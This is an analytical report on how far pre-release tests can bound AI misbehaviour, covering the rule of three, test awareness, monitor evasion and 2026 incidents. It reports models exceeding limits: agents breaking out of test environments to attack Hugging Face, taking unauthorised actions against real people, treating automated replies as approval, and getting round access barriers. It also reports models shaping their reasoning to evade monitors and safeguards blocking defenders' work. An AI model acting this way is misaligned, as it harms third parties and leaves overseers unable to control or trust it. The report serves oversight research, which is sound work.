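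Tests of tendency put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. In one set of office tasks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In another set, designed to be confusing, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of tests even though it had instructions about when to stop and ask the user. The rate in ordinary office work is probably much lower, but a bank that lets Astra make payments should have its own checks.

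Safeguard tests have to allow for an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI measured how often Astra resisted malicious instructions hidden in third-party material, such as a web page it was reading. It resisted 99.79% of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 330 attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979^330). A skilled attacker would learn from each failure and might need fewer attempts, though the developer might notice and block the attacker first.

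The testing firm Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario and estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a safeguard test can only show that particular people failed to get through in the time they had. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, but Amazon's researchers found a way past them within days.

### What a clean record proves

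Suppose a model passes every test. Let *p* be its true chance of failing on any one task. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

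After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, testers would get through 3,000 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to a model that performs 10 million tasks a day, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
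|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials alone can't establish that. The harm from 10,000 failures a day would depend on what they were. A badly worded letter is a nuisance, but a wrong command to a substation could cut off a town's power.

Testers can afford millions of trials if each one is a short question and answer, but long agent tasks cost far more. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs in Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and 30 million would cost about $5 billion. Approvers can therefore get tight bounds for brief exchanges but not for long, independent work on networks, where the most serious incidents of 2026 happened.

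In an unusually large simulation of its own coding work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, had Astra produce the next step in each, and used another model to imitate the tools Astra called. An automated monitor flagged 34 steps, or 0.063%, for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags.

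At Astra's rate, 10 million tasks a day would produce about 6,300 flags. The monitor put none of the steps in its highest category, for conduct that is part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound for that category is 0.0055%, or about 550 cases a day at that volume. OpenAI cautions that the simulation is better evidence about use by its own staff than by its customers.

### When the tests do not resemble real use

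The 3/*n* bound is valid only if the tests resemble the tasks the model will perform after release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research job that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, and Astra falsified no labels.

A tester who had used only the longer prompt would have calculated an upper bound of 3/20,000, or 0.015%. The arithmetic would have been right, but the failure rate for users who didn't add the explanation was 11 times higher. More trials with the longer prompt would have lowered the bound, moving it further from the failure rate for those users.

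A hospital usually knows how its staff will instruct a model, so it can test with similar instructions, but the developer of a general model has to guess what millions of customers will ask. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that test results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a complete system and then to several agents working together.

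Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo had only three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written of models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

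Disguising a test is difficult. In an April 2026 experiment summarised by UK AISI, an agent in a closed environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its staff, despite the testers' initial countermeasures.

OpenAI tried to account for the possibility that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. It excluded simulated tasks in which either model had written that it might be in one. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised the simulation, but a model can notice a test without writing that down.

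### Two tests that rank the same models differently

OpenAI and UK AISI each tested whether Astra stays within its instructions when given a very hard hacking problem, and their results conflict. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked a planted service outside its assigned target, but Astra never did.

UK AISI simulated a hacking challenge in which the internet seemed to be available and earlier attempts had failed. It switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. Other models simulated the responses from the outside world, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on the simulated third-party software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

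Both tests may be accurate. UK AISI counted completed attacks, so part of the difference may be that Astra is more skilled rather than more inclined to attack. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face breach. Astra's training also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of shortcut in OpenAI's test without becoming as careful about the kind in UK AISI's. OpenAI's system card says the test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

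Small changes in a test also affected the rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI's system card reports an earlier result from UK AISI in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The set-up or scoring presumably differed from the test that produced 29.2%. When the testers stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, it misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs. An operator could reduce the danger considerably by writing clear limits, but 2 in 500 is still too many for a model that runs thousands of such tasks a day.

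UK AISI regards Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its test. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

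Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An operator who requires human approval for dangerous actions therefore needs a technical block that stays in place until a person approves.

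An approver who had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought Astra far safer than its predecessor, while one who had seen only UK AISI's would have thought it more dangerous. This is a good reason to require tests from outsiders who choose their own scenarios. But even outsiders mostly look for problems they already know about. UK AISI based its test on past incidents and says finding new kinds of failure is still an urgent, unsolved problem.

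### Reading the model's reasoning

Testers could worry less about unfamiliar situations if they knew why a model behaved as it did. Leading models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use automated monitors to search this text for signs of bad intentions. Monitoring can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, but only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning.

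Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because it is often shorter and leaves out evidence the monitor needs. Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI tested this by asking models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In texts of similar length, Astra followed the rules in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk in its reasoning and then gave the correct answer.

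A model with this much control might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Astra evaded some monitors when staff told it to, and in some cases it tried to evade them after learning only that a monitor was present.

Other results are more reassuring. Monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning caught far more sabotage than monitors with access only to its reasoning. In one sabotage test, a specialised monitor with the full record missed almost nothing, although OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text. Concealment may therefore be limited to tasks Astra can do without writing down its reasoning, but it can do many more of these than earlier models could.

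METR had anticipated part of this problem in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. That model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra misbehaved less in most tests and that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

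These results could mean Astra is better behaved or that it is better at hiding what it does. OpenAI believes it is better behaved, and some of its evidence doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning, because an attack on a planted service leaves a record. For subtler conduct, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

METR thinks traditional pre-release tests cannot settle this question, because settling it requires deep access to the company's internal systems. This is a reason to prefer embedded evaluators to a government laboratory that receives a finished model for 30 days. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses in monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

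### Harm during testing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026 had broken out of OpenAI's internal hacking test. The incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark. After its own investigation in August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

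Hugging Face's defenders tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but the models' safeguards interfered, so they used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Axios also reports that Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the breach as "the first true AI safety incident".

Anthropic disclosed later in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own hacking tests. An outside partner had built the test environments. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic eventually counted four such incidents. It then searched its records for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, and found no other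 cases as serious. An outside review would be useful because Anthropic relied on its own model to find that model's misconduct.

UK AISI had its own incident in the same month. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. They switched off the developers' classifiers and deliberately gave the agents live internet access to test what a capable attacker could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

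In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

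UK AISI's own choices contributed to this. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in some prompts led agents to treat the task as having no permitted solution. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The figure of 10 runs out of 122, about 8%, is not a reliable estimate of how often these models misbehave, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind. The 3/*n* bound also assumes independent runs, so it fails when agents can influence each other, as they could at Hugging Face.

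An authority that approved or blocked releases could not have prevented these incidents by inspecting finished models, because the agents did the damage during tests. The versions UK AISI tested, with the classifiers off, were not on sale. Approval before release still protects the public from later misuse, but somebody also has to control internal deployment and the tests.

More realistic tests can be more dangerous. A model with live internet access and real software is less likely to recognise that it is being tested, but it can also do more harm. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access and has introduced tighter network controls. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company and alerts staff who can stop the model. It also tests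 the model's behaviour before allowing employees to use it widely.

Short reviews before internal deployment can miss problems too. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only once they did, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute considers testing before release necessary but wants developers to rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

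### Safety cases before training continues

One proposal is to require a safety case before a developer may continue training a model or release it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both developing and releasing AI systems, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

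Such a rule could work like this:

1. Before training starts, the developer and a reviewer agree on points at which training must stop, for example after a certain amount of computing or when the model reaches a certain score in a hacking test.
2. At each point, the developer explains why the next stage is safe enough. It might argue that the model is not capable of serious harm, that it cannot reach outside networks, or that staff would notice an attack and stop it in time.
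3. The developer supplies evidence for each claim, and the reviewer looks for weaknesses.
4. If the reviewer accepts the case, training continues on stated conditions. If a later test or incident contradicts one of the claims, training stops again.

This procedure would have required OpenAI to explain in July why its agents could not leave the test environment, and to convince someone else. It might not have helped Anthropic, which believed that its tests had no internet connection. A reviewer who read the documents would have believed the same, and would have had to try the connection to discover the mistake.

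OpenAI already requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, but it decides itself whether those safeguards are good enough. A full safety-case rule would give that decision to an outside reviewer and could also cover models below the Critical level.

Safety cases rely on the same tests as other forms of approval, so they have the same problems. A developer arguing that the next stage of training is safe also has to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. UK AISI's experts expected that no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy, and they were wrong. The simplest argument to make is that a model can't do something dangerous. The institute published a template for this kind of argument in 2024, but the argument stops working as models improve. The developer then has to rely on containment, monitoring and the model's good behaviour.

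An argument that relies on several claims can also be weaker than it looks. If a case depends on four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%. Independent barriers, by contrast, make failure less likely. If an agent has to get past three barriers and each fails independently one time in ten, all three fail one time in a thousand. But barriers often share a weakness. In UK AISI's test, the internet was open, the classifiers were off and nobody was watching live, all because of how staff had designed one evaluation. Multiplying the three probabilities would have greatly underestimated the chance that all three would fail.

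The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. AI developers could make the same mistake if they prepare a new safety case for every stage of training and reviewers nearly always accept it.

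A national rule on training, like national approval of releases, would leave foreign rivals free to carry on. Reviewers would also need enough staff to respond quickly, because expensive computers would stand idle during each review. Even a sound case for continued training could not cover a common-cause failure, because nobody knows at that stage how many hospitals, banks and utilities will rely on the model.
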